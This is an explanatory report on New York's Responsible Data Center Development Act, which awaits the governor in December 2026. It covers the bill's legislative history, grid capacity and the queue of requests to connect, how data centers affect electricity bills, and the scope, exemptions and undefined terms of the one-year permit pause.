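# New York's Responsible Data Center Development Act: the bill before the governor in December 2026

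## What bill is before New York's governor, and how did it get there?

Both houses of the New York State Legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026. As of early December, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had neither signed nor vetoed it. If she signs it, the state will stop issuing environmental permits for large new data centers for one year and study the industry's effects. The bill also sets lasting rules on who pays for the data centers' power and water, how much of their electricity must be renewable, how much construction workers earn, and what the data centers owe nearby towns.

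A narrower pause is already in force. On July 14, Hochul signed an executive order that halts state permitting for one year for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026). The bill's threshold is lower, at 20 megawatts. The executive order did not enact the Legislature's bill.

Reporters have confused the bill with Hochul's order. In July, the technology site Tom's Hardware reported in *New York enacts one-year data center ban* that Hochul had signed Senate Bill S10642, but she had signed the order. As late as December 2, the summary line above Dalban (2026), *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, called the bill "a state law" while also placing it on its way to the governor's desk.

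It also has two numbers. Gonzalez's version in the Senate was S10642 and the Assembly's was A11560, and on the day of the vote the Senate dropped its own copy and took up the Assembly's, as LegiScan's *NY S10642* (2026) records. Strictly speaking, then, the bill that awaits Hochul is A11560. (Anyone searching for it should know that a press release of June 5, the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), transposes two digits at one point and gives S.10462.)

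### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that do work for people somewhere else. The law firm Cuddy & Feder says data centers typically contain servers, storage systems, switches and routers, and have uses including cloud services, AI, online payments and streaming. Nearly all the electricity the computers use becomes heat, so the building needs cooling, often with water. Most data centers also have backup generators in case the grid fails.

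Senator George Borrello, a Republican who opposed the bill, estimated during the floor debate that New York already has roughly 120 to 140 data centers (New York State Senate, *The Stenographic Record*, 2026). Most are small compared with what developers now want to build, and AI accounts for much of the difference. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and answering users' requests takes more chips, day and night. Chips working on the same job need very fast connections, which is one reason to put them on a single site.

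The industry calls the biggest data centers "hyperscale", but the term has no fixed size. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's Senate sponsor, uses it for anything above 20 megawatts, whereas Hochul's order starts at 50 megawatts. In the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill* (2026), she argues for treating hyperscale sites separately because they strain the grid in a way most data centers do not.

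A megawatt measures how fast something uses electricity. Gonzalez told the Senate that one megawatt can power a thousand homes. That is an average of one kilowatt per home, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, a reasonable round figure for an American household. At that rate, a 20-megawatt data center running at full power uses as much electricity as 20,000 homes, and a 50-megawatt one uses as much as 50,000.

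The bill classifies data centers by *peak* demand, the most power a site draws at any one time, while the figure for homes is an average. A site that peaks at 20 megawatts will therefore usually use somewhat less power than 20,000 homes. Under the bill, a computing site counts as a data center if its peak demand is at least 1 megawatt, and as a large data center if it is at least 20. The pause applies only to large data centers, but some of the other rules also cover smaller ones.

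### Who decides what gets built

The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) issues the state's environmental permits, including those a big data center can need for its generators or for the water it takes in and discharges. The bill would impose its pause only by requiring DEC to stop issuing environmental permits for large new data centers. Gonzalez told the Senate that the bill does not affect the approvals that towns and counties give or refuse.

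The Public Service Commission (PSC), whose staff agency is the Department of Public Service, sets what utilities may charge for electricity. It sets prices by rate class, a group of customers who all pay the same prices on the same terms. Much of what customers pay covers wires and substations, so if a utility builds a new substation for a data center, the design of the rate classes largely determines whether the data center or all customers pay for it. The PSC was already holding its own proceeding on data centers when the Senate took up the bill.

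The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which is not a state agency, runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power market. A developer who wants to connect a very large facility applies to NYISO and waits in the interconnection queue while NYISO studies whether the grid can carry the load. In June, 28 large data centers were in the queue, by Gonzalez's count. Many projects in the queue never get built, so it is better evidence of developers' interest than of future construction.

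Gonzalez said that projects spend two to five years in the queue and that a developer could keep its place there during the pause, so she concluded that a year without DEC permits would not be a serious setback. Her argument is good for a project near the start of the queue, but weaker for one that has nearly finished, because the lack of a DEC permit could be what delays construction.

### The bills that came first

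The first version of the pause was much longer. In February 2026, Senator Liz Krueger introduced S9144, which the New York State Senate described as a three-year moratorium on permits for data centers. Gonzalez joined Krueger as a lead sponsor, and Assemblymember Anna Kelles carried the same bill in the Assembly as A10141.

On March 2, more than 100 community, environmental and faith organizations wrote to Hochul and to legislators asking for passage of the data center moratorium bill. Food & Water Watch, the environmental organization that organized the letter, announced it in *100+ New York Groups Call for Passage of Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026). According to the announcement, the state would have had to assess the industry's environmental and economic effects and adopt regulations to address them before anyone could build a new data center. That condition is stricter than a fixed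 end date because construction would have had to wait for the rules.

Other legislators had been working on separate pieces of the problem. Gonzalez's announcement of June 2 names six Senate bills that went into the final one. Kelles, in a newsletter that the New York State Assembly published after the session, names five Assembly bills. The two lists overlap, and together they come to this:

- The moratorium: S9144 (Krueger and Gonzalez) and A10141 (Kelles).
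- Utility costs: the Accountability of Costs for Data Centers Act, or AC/DC Act, which was S8540 under Gonzalez and A9039 under Assemblymember Didi Barrett. Its aim was to protect other customers from the cost of serving data centers.
- Energy and sustainability: two more Gonzalez bills, the New York Sustainable Data Centers Bill (S6394A) and the Homegrown Energy Act (S10546).
- Water use: S10847, from Senator Leroy Comrie.
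- Modernizing the grid: S8546, from Senator Rachel May.
- Benefits for host communities: A9297, from Assemblymember Yudelka Tapia.
- Two further bills by Kelles, A9086 and A10852.

Kelles writes that the bill's labor rules do not appear to derive from any of the five Assembly bills. Gonzalez told the Senate that the bill has labor language because the building trades unions had been part of the discussions.

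Kelles says the proposals went into one omnibus bill because state budget negotiations had dragged on, leaving about a week for all other policy, and a single bill was the quickest way to use that time. She adds that the omnibus narrows some of the old bills' provisions, expands others and adds some new ones. Because it is one bill, Hochul cannot approve the utility rules without the moratorium, or the reverse, unless she negotiates changes with the Legislature.

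### Three days in June

Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, and Barrett, who chairs the Assembly's Energy Committee, introduced the omnibus on Monday, June 1. *New York lawmakers plan to OK one-year data center moratorium* (French, 2026) reported that the Legislature appeared ready to act by Tuesday afternoon. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie told a news conference that day, "Yes, we intend to pass it" (Bloomberg Government, *New York Moving One-Year Pause on Data Centers*, 2026).

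Hochul had not supported a moratorium outright at that point, according to Bloomberg Government. The Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban* reported that she had suggested such decisions were better left to local governments. Six weeks later, she imposed a statewide pause.

Between February and June, the sponsors cut the moratorium from three years to one. Gonzalez said on the Senate floor that they had wanted as much time as possible but shortened the moratorium in response to opposition from groups including the building trades. She called one year "a reasonable compromise" because projects already wait so long in NYISO's queue.

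In the debate on June 4, the last scheduled day of the session, four Republican senators pressed Gonzalez on that compromise. Bill Weber asked what the Legislature would have when the one-year moratorium ended. Gonzalez said it would have an environmental impact report by DEC, covering the state's existing data centers and future growth, their use of land, water and electricity, their pollution, and the public money they receive. Mario Mattera asked why she had not proposed a study without a moratorium, and predicted that one year would turn into several. Gonzalez replied that she could not say what the state would need until the report existed, which left open whether the moratorium would be extended.

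Pam Helming doubted that at least four agencies could gather the data, hold five public hearings and publish their findings in twelve months. Gonzalez corrected her, saying the report is due in 18 months, but agreed that even this was an aggressive schedule. A few minutes later, Borrello pointed out that the state would pause permits for a year and get its answers after a year and a half. His arithmetic is right, and Gonzalez had no real reply in the debate beyond saying that legislators would have to keep the agencies on schedule. The gap looks like a drawback of the compromise, since a three-year pause would have left ample room for an 18-month study.

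Mattera and Borrello also objected that the bill would take decisions away from towns and counties. Gonzalez answered that it would strengthen their position, because a town board negotiating alone with Google or Amazon is badly outmatched, and state law would now guarantee a public hearing and community benefits before DEC issued a permit. She said some places, including the Town of Dryden, had already acted on their own because the state had no rules. Newsday reported that the Democrats who lead the Legislature had heard from local governments and residents who felt overwhelmed by the industry's growth.

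The Assembly passed the bill 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The Senate then passed it, and the bill was back in the Assembly by the end of the day.

The better figure for the Senate vote is 43 to 17, which appears in the roll call in PolicyRisk's *Enacts the responsible data center development act*, a page on a site that tracks legislation, and on the news site TechInformed. Best Law Firms reports 44 to 16. PolicyRisk lists its roll call under "House", but 60 votes is far too few for the 150-seat Assembly, and two other Senate roll calls that day also totaled 60. Both houses narrowly cleared two-thirds of their full membership, the share needed to override a veto.

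The chambers voted "largely along party lines", according to Newsday. Supporters call the bill bipartisan, which is true in a limited sense, since PolicyRisk marks one of its 34 Assembly cosponsors, Anil Beephan Jr., as a Republican.

At that point, New York stood to become the first state with a statewide moratorium on data centers. Maine's legislature had already passed an 18-month moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

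### Half a year of waiting

Hochul's July 14 order made New York the first, while the bill remained at the same stage. Her staff told Axios that she chose an order because it was the fastest route, and that she would keep working with the Legislature (*New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026).

A wait like this is normal in Albany, so the delay by itself is poor evidence of what Hochul intends to do. Legislators passed more than 750 bills in the 2026 session, and she had signed a little over 175 of them by the start of September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). Her office usually calls for bills in batches, and she has often left the larger or more contentious ones until late in the year. In 2025, she didn't decide on a medical aid in dying bill until mid-December. Hochul said in Buffalo over the summer that her staff "pressure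 test" a bill and consult the people it would affect before she reviews it herself.

In August, a group of legislators campaigning for the bill toured places where companies want to build data centers. About 200 people gathered at Salt Point Natural Area in Lansing to ask Hochul to sign it, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. The company TeraWulf has proposed a data center in Lansing, a Finger Lakes town. Gonzalez resumed the push after the November election, arguing that the results had strengthened the case for more safeguards. She was due to attend a public discussion in a Rochester church on November 10.

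The most recent event was a rally on December 2, where Gonzalez spoke. The demand, as in August, was that Hochul sign the bill. Food & Water Watch said more than 100 community leaders and environmental advocates attended, in a release datelined New York City and carried by Targeted News Service.

The bill had apparently not formally reached the governor by early December. After both houses pass a bill in New York, the Legislature has to deliver it to the governor, and in practice it does so when the governor's office asks. The last step in PolicyRisk's timeline for A11560 is its return to the Assembly on June 4. On November 10, the official record still listed the bill as passed by both houses, according to FingerLakes1.com's *Gonzalez renews data center bill push* (2026). The Senate's website has a separate status for bills that have gone to the governor, so this suggests the bill had not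 yet been delivered. Dalban's article of December 2 described it as still on its way.

None of these accounts gives a delivery date. The Legislature had probably not delivered the bill by December 2, though the accounts may have missed a delivery in the last days of November. Delivery in early December would not be unusually late. S7599, a technology bill from the previous year, passed in June 2025 and went to the governor on December 8, according to Open States, another tracker of legislation. The date matters because the governor's deadline for a decision runs from delivery, not from the Legislature's vote.

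## How much electricity do the planned data centers want, and do they raise household bills?

Developers have asked to connect data centers that would draw about 9,700 megawatts in New York, close to a third of the state's peak demand in 2025. They will probably build only a fraction of that, but even this could raise household bills because the state is running short of power plants. However, most of the evidence on prices comes from a neighboring grid, and new data centers account for little of what New Yorkers pay today.

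### What is in the queue

NYISO's interconnection queue held six large projects in 2022, requesting a total of 1,045 megawatts. On May 1, 2026, it held 51, requesting 12,670 megawatts, according to NYISO's *Power Trends 2026*. NYISO had counted 29 projects in July 2025, and JD Supra's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process* reports 48 by the end of that December.

| Date | Projects | Megawatts | What the figure counts |
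|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 1,045 | All large power users |
| July 2025 | 29 | 6,055 | All large power users |
| December 31, 2025 | 48 | About 12,000 | All large power users |
| May 1, 2026 | 51 | 12,670 | All large power users |
| June 5, 2026 | 28 | 9,682 | Data centers only |

The last row is Gonzalez's count, which the New York State Senate published the day after the vote. It is lower because the queue also includes chip factories, other manufacturing and hydrogen production.

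People often treat the whole queue as data centers. Kelles wrote in her newsletter, on the New York State Assembly's website, that over 12 gigawatts of data center proposals were waiting. That is about right for the whole queue, but about 3 gigawatts too high for data centers if Gonzalez's count is correct. A figure of nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers, which circulated in May, probably also came from the whole queue, since the New York Public Service Commission (2026) had put the load in NYISO's queue at 11.9 gigawatts in February. Campaigners give a figure closer to Gonzalez's, an estimated 10 gigawatts for more than 30 data centers, in Food & Water Watch's *NY State Legislators and Advocates Demand AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

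The queue also omits some data centers. A large user has to go through NYISO's process only if it exceeds 10 megawatts on the high-voltage network or 80 megawatts on local lines, according to the *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026), the annual review by NYISO's independent market monitoring unit. A 50-megawatt data center on a local line would count as large under the bill but would not appear in the queue.

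### How much is 12 gigawatts?

New York's electricity demand peaked at 31,405 megawatts in 2025. The whole queue equals 40% of that peak, and the data centers in it equal 31%. Comparing them with the peak is fair because a data center that runs day and night adds nearly its full load to the hour of highest demand.

Kelles wrote that 12 gigawatts is almost double the energy that all the state's households consume. Her comparison is about right if the data centers draw 12 gigawatts every hour of the year. They would then use about 105 million megawatt-hours a year, while New York's homes buy roughly 50 million, based on sales data from the US Energy Information Administration.

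(Gonzalez's rule of a thousand homes per megawatt gives a lower answer. It turns 12 gigawatts into 12 million homes, in a state with somewhat under 8 million households. The two answers differ because New Yorkers, many of whom live in apartments, use less electricity than the rule assumes.)

The problem with the claim is that it assumes developers will build everything in the queue, that all of it is data centers, and that they will run at full power every hour of the year. The ratio drops to about 1.7 with Gonzalez's 9,682 megawatts, and to about 0.3 with the 1,700 megawatts of new data centers that NYISO expects by 2036. Even 1,700 megawatts is a lot of electricity for a few dozen buildings at most.

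### Why the queue overstates what developers will build

Joining the queue commits a developer to very little. Of the 51 projects in the queue on May 1, only one was under construction, and 33 had not yet completed NYISO's system impact study, which checks whether a new load would harm the high-voltage grid.

The queue probably overstates how much load will be connected. About 500 megawatts of large loads, mostly cryptocurrency mining, entered service in New York over the past decade, according to NYISO's market monitoring unit. Developers now want to connect 25 times as much by 2030. They still need permits, financing and customers, and any of these can fall through after the grid studies are complete. Proposed power plants have run into the same problem. Since 2019, more than 100 clean energy projects with over 14,000 megawatts of capacity have finished NYISO's process, and 14 of them,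 with 4,561 megawatts, are under construction.

NYISO's forecasters seem to discount the queue heavily. In July 2025, when it stood at about 6,000 megawatts, they expected 2,500 to 4,000 megawatts of it to be on the grid by 2035. By May 2026, another 6,600 megawatts of applications had doubled the queue, but they expected at most about 2,880 megawatts to be on the grid by 2040.

Forecasts like this involve a lot of judgment. NYISO MMU writes that the grid operator cannot predict how many of the projects will exist in the long run, and the amount built could be well above or below 2,880 megawatts. The problem is worse in Texas, where planners are assessing more than 233 gigawatts of requests from large users, more than twice the state's record peak demand, according to Utility Dive.

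### A shortage from 2033

On November 18, NYISO published its latest Reliability Needs Assessment, a ten-year outlook for the grid that it produces every two years. NYISO projected a statewide shortage of generating capacity for the first time, according to Business Standard's *New York faces looming power shortage as data centre demand surges* (2026). The projected shortage grows from about 225 megawatts in 2033 to about 1,850 megawatts by 2036.

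A "shortage" here means that the grid is projected to miss its reliability standard, which allows an average of 0.1 days a year (one day in ten years) on which the grid operator has to cut off some customers for lack of supply. *2026 RNA* (Popa and Burrell, 2026), which presented NYISO's preliminary results in July, projects 0.036 such days in 2031, 0.115 in 2033 and 0.596 in 2036. The gap in megawatts is the amount of perfectly dependable capacity needed to bring the figure back to 0.1, and the final statewide gap was almost the same as the preliminary one.

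In this model, the grid would miss its reliability standard by a factor of six by 2036. Customers would face about two hours of shortage a year, and the undelivered electricity would be roughly 0.001% of annual demand. Grid planners would consider that a serious failure, but it is far from routine blackouts.

NYISO assumed that large customers would add 2,700 megawatts of demand by 2036, about 1,700 from data centers and 1,000 from manufacturing, according to *When data centers use power could shape New York's grid shortfall* (2026) on FingerLakes1.com. The data centers' share is nearly as big as the whole projected shortfall in 2036. But NYISO also assumed that about 2,600 megawatts of aging power plants would be unavailable by then, and by the same rough arithmetic, that loss alone could account for the shortfall. Two smaller pressures in the July results are the planned retirement of 517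 megawatts of the New York Power Authority's small gas plants and a fall from 3,500 to 2,500 megawatts in the emergency help that New York can expect from its neighbors.

From the sixth year of the study onward, NYISO treats a unit as a risk once it passes the age by which 95% of similar capacity has retired. This assumption about old plants deserves some caution because it isn't based on a list of announced closures.

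Data centers could shrink the gap by using less power when the grid is under strain. NYISO modeled a case in which new data centers can do this, and the 2036 shortage fell from about 1,850 to 850 megawatts. That case looks optimistic at present because, according to NYISO MMU, most of the large users in the queue have told NYISO that they don't intend to cut back at peak times or build their own generation. Promises to cut back may not last either. A cryptocurrency mine that agrees to switch off at peaks can pass its study on that basis and later convert to a less flexible business, and it is unclear whether it would need a new study.

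NYISO found separate deficits in New York City and the Lower Hudson Valley starting in 2032. New transmission lines can help in those areas, but moving power around the state won't close the statewide gap, which is due to a lack of supply.

These findings may well change, since NYISO's 2022 and 2024 assessments each identified a reliability need that disappeared after planners updated their demand forecasts. But the grid already has little spare capacity. Oil & Energy's *New York Electric Grid Faces Narrow Reliability Margin Heading Into Summer* (2026) reported that NYISO had 34,615 megawatts of resources for the summer of 2026 to cover a forecast peak of 31,578 and required reserves of 2,620. That leaves a margin of 417 megawatts, the smallest in recent history, and the average data center in Gonzalez's count would use 346 megawatts.

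### How a data center changes other people's bills

A new data center can raise both the delivery charge on a household's electric bill, which pays for wires and substations, and the supply charge, which pays for the electricity itself and the power plants kept ready to produce it.

When a utility builds a substation to deliver power to a data center, it recovers the cost, plus a return for its investors, over several decades, either from the data center or from all its customers.

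According to NYISO, the interconnection process generally makes developers pay for the upgrades their projects require. That protection is limited for data centers. NYISO MMU points out that NYISO's study of a new load doesn't produce binding requirements for upgrades. The developer then negotiates an agreement with the local utility, and NYISO is not a party to it. How well households are protected therefore depends on the utility and the PSC, and the bill's separate rate class for large data centers would apply at that level.

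Supply costs are harder to see and could be higher. Companies that sell electricity must also buy *capacity*, which means paying power plants to be available when demand peaks. When peak demand grows faster than the supply of plants, the price of capacity rises for every buyer.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose existing customers need 30,000 megawatts of capacity at $50,000 per megawatt a year, for a total of $1.5 billion. Data centers then add 1,500 megawatts of demand, and the price rises to $70,000. The data centers pay $105 million for their own capacity, but existing customers now pay $2.1 billion, $600 million more than before, for the same 30,000 megawatts. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing plants.

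High capacity prices are supposed to attract new power plants and discourage new demand. But that takes years, and the market monitoring unit for NYISO, the state's grid operator, thinks developers might keep building data centers even when those prices reach shortage levels.

Wholesale energy prices work in a similar way. The grid operator runs the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs in a given hour sets the price that all buyers pay. When demand rises, the operator runs older and more expensive plants.

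The way New York divides capacity costs also shifts some of them between customers. Each supplier's share depends on how much electricity its customers use in the grid's single peak hour. A customer who cuts back in that hour lowers its supplier's share and can also be paid for cutting back. NYISO MMU estimates that this shifted $34 million onto other suppliers in the 2025–26 capacity year. The estimate covers every kind of customer in NYISO's programs, so it doesn't measure what data centers cost, but a large data center that cut its use in the peak hour could benefit from the same rule.

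Some data centers never open, and others close early. If a utility has already built a substation for one of them, the utility's remaining customers have to pay for it unless the developer has put up a guarantee.

Planning can produce the same result on a larger scale. When NYISO identifies a reliability need, it asks for proposals to meet it, and the local transmission owner must offer a backstop that customers would pay for. Including speculative data centers in forecasts may lead planners to buy capacity or keep old plants open for demand that never arrives, but leaving them out risks a real shortage. NYISO MMU recommends that NYISO stop trying to accommodate new load in advance and instead report how much each part of the grid can take, with data centers contracting for new plants themselves. This matters for the November assessment, which includes 1,700 megawatts of mostly unbuilt data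 centers.

### How it can lower them

The argument on the other side is that a large new customer can lower the average charge, because most delivery costs are fixed. For example, a utility with $1 billion a year in fixed costs that sells 10 million megawatt-hours has to charge $100 for each. A data center of about 230 megawatts, running constantly, would buy another 2 million megawatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $100 million a year in costs, the average charge falls to about $92, and everybody gains. If it adds $300 million, the charge rises to about $108. The break-even point is $200 million, when the data center costs as much per megawatt-hour to serve as the existing customers.

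This assumes that the data center pays the same rate as everyone else. If it negotiates a discount, the break-even point is lower. The New York Public Service Commission accepted the general argument in February, when it opened its proceeding on large loads. It wrote that all customers could benefit if a better connection process attracted new loads and economic development. It was also looking for ways to ease the facilities' effect on rates.

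### What the price evidence shows

Gonzalez told Inside Climate News, in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*, that the state needed to protect communities from rising utility bills. Her June 5 announcement said that bills had gone up for residents near new data centers in Virginia and Georgia, but it gave no figures. The comparison is weak evidence that data centers raise bills. A utility normally charges the same residential rate across its whole territory, so people near a data center pay no more per unit than people fifty miles away. Bills have also gone up in many places without data centers.

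New data centers can't explain much of the recent pressure on New York's bills, and the worry about them is mainly about the next ten years. The large loads added in the past decade total 500 megawatts, less than 2% of peak demand. Since 2019, according to NYISO, power plants with 4.4 gigawatts of capacity have shut down, while new ones have added only 2.9 gigawatts. NYISO also links noticeable cost increases to a DEC rule that forced some of the dirtiest plants to clean up or close.

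The strongest evidence that data centers can raise prices comes from PJM, the grid that covers New Jersey, most of Pennsylvania and all or part of eleven other states. In December 2025, PJM held an auction for the capacity it will need in the year starting June 2027. The capacity cost $16.4 billion, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of that, or 40%, to data centers, according to Utility Dive. The monitor said market conditions were "almost entirely the result of large load additions from data centers".

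A figure like this is a model estimate that compares the actual auction with a hypothetical one without data centers. It is a good guide to the size of the effect in a tight market, where few plants are spare and each extra megawatt is expensive. It is less reliable over the long run, because lower demand might have led some plants to close, which would have pushed prices back up a little.

PJM's $6.5 billion also includes data centers that exist only in forecasts, so its customers can end up paying for data centers that nobody builds. New York buys capacity in auctions covering six months or a single month, so a speculative project for 2033 can't directly raise the capacity price that New Yorkers pay this winter. But New York's market gives less warning. If several large data centers open in a year when the margin is around 400 megawatts, prices could jump before anyone has time to build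 a power plant.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and the consultancy Brattle compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that average retail electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall where electricity use grew most. This is consistent with the fixed-cost argument and counts against the idea that new demand always raises electricity prices.

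This comparison across states is harder to apply to New York. It shows only a correlation, and the states differ in many other ways. Low prices may also be partly a cause of the growth, because cheap power can attract data centers. An average over all customers can fall even while households pay more. Most importantly, the benefit depends on spare capacity. A state with idle plants and underused power lines can sell more electricity at little extra cost, but New York expects to run out of spare generating capacity.

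The two bodies of evidence are compatible, since one is mostly about spreading fixed costs and the other about scarcity. A large data center on a part of the network with spare room might well reduce a New York household's delivery charge, if the data center pays a full share. The supply charge would probably rise until new power plants open, which is a slow process. The state wants up to 5 gigawatts of new nuclear power, but that is years away, and the Trump administration has moved to block offshore wind projects. Rate classes also help less with supply charges, because NYISO's auctions set the price of capacity, and households pay it whether or not they share a substation with a data center.

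## What would the one-year pause stop, and what would it let through?

The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would bar DEC for one year from issuing any permit, certificate, registration, license or other approval to a data center with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. It would not forbid building data centers. The pause would be in Article 31, a new part of the Environmental Conservation Law, and would start the day Hochul signs the bill, when it takes effect.

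A large project that needs nothing from DEC could therefore go ahead. Because the ban covers only the issuing of permits, DEC could apparently keep reviewing applications during the year and approve them as soon as the ban ended.

All other approvals would continue. Town boards could rezone land and approve site plans, NYISO could continue its grid studies, and federal agencies could issue their own permits. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the moratorium "not a blanket freeze" in its summary, *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval*. The earlier moratorium bill, S9144, went much further. Its amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) would have barred state agencies and local governments from approving the siting, construction or opening of a large data center, so a developer couldn't have used the pause to collect town approvals.

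### Which permits a data center needs

Wetlands, air, water and stormwater approvals are among those a data center can need from DEC, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). What a particular project needs depends on its site and design:

- Backup generators, which usually burn diesel, can need an air approval. This ranges from a simple registration for small sources to a permit under Title V of the federal Clean Air Act for the largest, which DEC also issues.
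- A system that can take 100,000 gallons a day or more from a lake, river or aquifer needs a water withdrawal permit. A data center that buys its water from a public supplier does not, because the supplier holds the permit.
- Releasing cooling water into a lake or stream requires a discharge permit. Sending it to a public sewer generally doesn't.
- Building in or beside a protected wetland or stream needs a permit too.
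- A builder who disturbs an acre or more of land needs coverage for stormwater, the runoff from the construction site. DEC has issued a general permit for this, and builders join it by filing a notice and preparing a plan to control the runoff.

A project in Lansing shows how short the list can be. Cayuga Operating Company's *Full Environmental Assessment Form* (2025) describes three AI data centers with a combined demand of 138 megawatts on the grounds of a former power plant. The company planned to recirculate its cooling water and buy about 3,000 gallons a day from the public supply, roughly what ten households use. It listed no stationary source of air pollution once the buildings were running. On those answers, the project would need neither a withdrawal permit nor an air permit. (A data center of that size without backup generators would be unusual, so the answer on air may not last.)

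But construction would disturb about 43 acres and remove 2.3 acres of wetland. The company said it would consult DEC and the US Army Corps of Engineers about whether the wetland is protected, and would get permits if it is. DEC's authority over this 138-megawatt project may therefore rest only on the wetland and stormwater runoff from the construction site.

Stream wants to build three 664,000-square-foot buildings at STAMP, an industrial park in the town of Alabama in western New York. The town's draft *Supplemental Findings Statement* (May 2026) found no wetlands in the areas Stream would develop. The project would still need coverage under a stormwater permit, and The Batavian, a local news site, reported that a data center at STAMP would need air and water permits.

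Almost any large data center on open land will disturb more than an acre and so need stormwater coverage, which means that blocking this coverage could stop most such projects. Hochul's order doesn't block it, because the order applies only to discretionary approvals. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) advises clients that registrations and coverage under existing general permits "still have a clear path forward". The bill isn't limited to discretionary approvals, and its list of banned approvals includes registrations.

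Stormwater coverage probably counts as an "other form of approval" under the bill. A developer could argue that DEC issued the general permit before the pause began, and that a builder who files a notice under it receives no new approval. If DEC or a court agreed, a project on a dry site with town water and no generators could proceed. If not, the pause would stop nearly every new large data center on open land, and the projects that could still proceed would mostly be conversions of existing buildings.

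The ban covers approvals issued "to a large data center", so other companies, such as a utility building the power line that will serve one, could probably still get DEC permits.

### What the exemptions cover

During the pause, DEC could still modify, renew, reissue or recertify any approval it had already given. If a data center's air permit expired halfway through the year, for example, DEC could renew it. The exemption covers "any previously issued permit", not just those that data centers hold. A developer at a former power plant might try to take over and modify the plant's old permits instead of applying for new ones, though DEC might not accept this.

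The pause also doesn't apply to large data centers that start construction on or before the day the bill takes effect. *New York State Legislature Passes Bill to Examine Data Center Impacts* (Hirschfeld, 2026) presents this as a result of the exemption for renewals, but the bill's text makes the two exemptions separate, and a project has to meet only one. The construction exemption helps developers more because it allows entirely new permits.

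The bill's definition of a data center excludes facilities that a public research institution controls and uses for research, so none of Article 31 applies to them. The institution can control a facility through majority ownership, operation or a contract. The bill doesn't define "public research institution", so it's unclear whether private universities qualify. A private company doing its own research would not be excluded. This matters in Lansing, where the application describes the buildings as "research and training based".

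DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that the bill, like the order, also has exemptions for education and medical care. The Senate's printed text has neither exemption, so a hospital group's data center would be subject to the pause if it reached 20 megawatts, though few hospitals need one that large.

### What counts as construction, and as one site

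The bill doesn't define "commencing construction", which could mean felling trees, grading the land, demolishing an old building or pouring foundations. Federal air pollution rules use a stricter test for large new sources. The owner must have the permits needed to build, and must have either begun continuous work on site or signed contracts that would be costly to cancel.

For a project built in phases, the definition could determine how much is exempt. The first phase in Lansing would include grading the whole site and building the northern data center, with the other two buildings to follow. If grading counts as construction and the exemption covers the entire project, a few weeks of grading before the governor signs the bill could exempt all 138 megawatts. If only foundation work counts, or if DEC judges each building separately, the same grading might exempt little or nothing.

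The cutoff is also the date the bill is signed, not June 4, when the Legislature voted on it. Developers have therefore had since the vote to start projects, if they already had the approvals required for early work.

Splitting a project to stay under 20 megawatts would be harder but still possible. The bill adds together facilities "under common ownership or control at the same site", so one company's two 15-megawatt buildings on one parcel would count as a single 30-megawatt data center. Setting up a subsidiary for each building wouldn't help, because indirect control also counts.

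The weak point is "same site", which the bill also doesn't define. S9144 covered contiguous, adjacent or otherwise connected sites, but the bill omits those words. A developer with two parcels on opposite sides of a road could argue that they are two sites. The Alabama project has a north campus and a south campus, each with its own substation. Each campus is almost certainly above 20 megawatts, so counting them as separate sites wouldn't exempt Stream's project, but a smaller developer could copy the layout. Unrelated companies could also build four 19-megawatt data centers side by side in one business park, and the pause wouldn't apply to any of them even though they would draw 76 megawatts together.

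Davis Polk has suggested that clients with early-stage projects consider restructuring them to fall below the order's 50-megawatt threshold. Lawyers would presumably give similar advice about the bill's 20-megawatt threshold if Hochul signs it.

A data center that hasn't been built has no peak demand, so DEC would have to use a forecast. The bill's definition includes facilities that have only applied for utility service, which Greenberg Traurig notes could bring in early-stage projects. The load requested in that application would be the natural figure to use, but a developer could request 19 megawatts in 2027 and more in 2028.

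Gonzalez said in the Senate debate that she expected chapter amendments, follow-up bills that change a newly signed law. Those amendments would be the easiest place to add the missing definitions. Without the definitions, DEC would have to interpret the terms itself, and developers could challenge its interpretation in court.

### A hearing before each permit

Article 31 also contains a rule with no end date. Before DEC approves anything for a large data center, the company must hold at least one in-person public hearing in a host community, and it must do so at least three months before the approval. It has to give residents at least 30 days' notice. The notice must include:

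- the time and place of the hearing, a summary of the project and its exact location
- a detailed explanation of its projected energy use and its effects on the energy system
- the same for its water use and wastewater
- the state and local economic incentives that the company has already won or is applying for.

At the hearing, the company must explain how it will reduce harm to the community and the environment. It also pays for the hearing, including the costs of the state agencies involved.

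This gives residents information and a chance to object, but no veto. Article 31 doesn't require DEC to respond to what they say, and one hearing is enough even for a project that spans several towns. The main gain for residents is that they would learn about the project's water use and subsidies at least three months before DEC could approve it.

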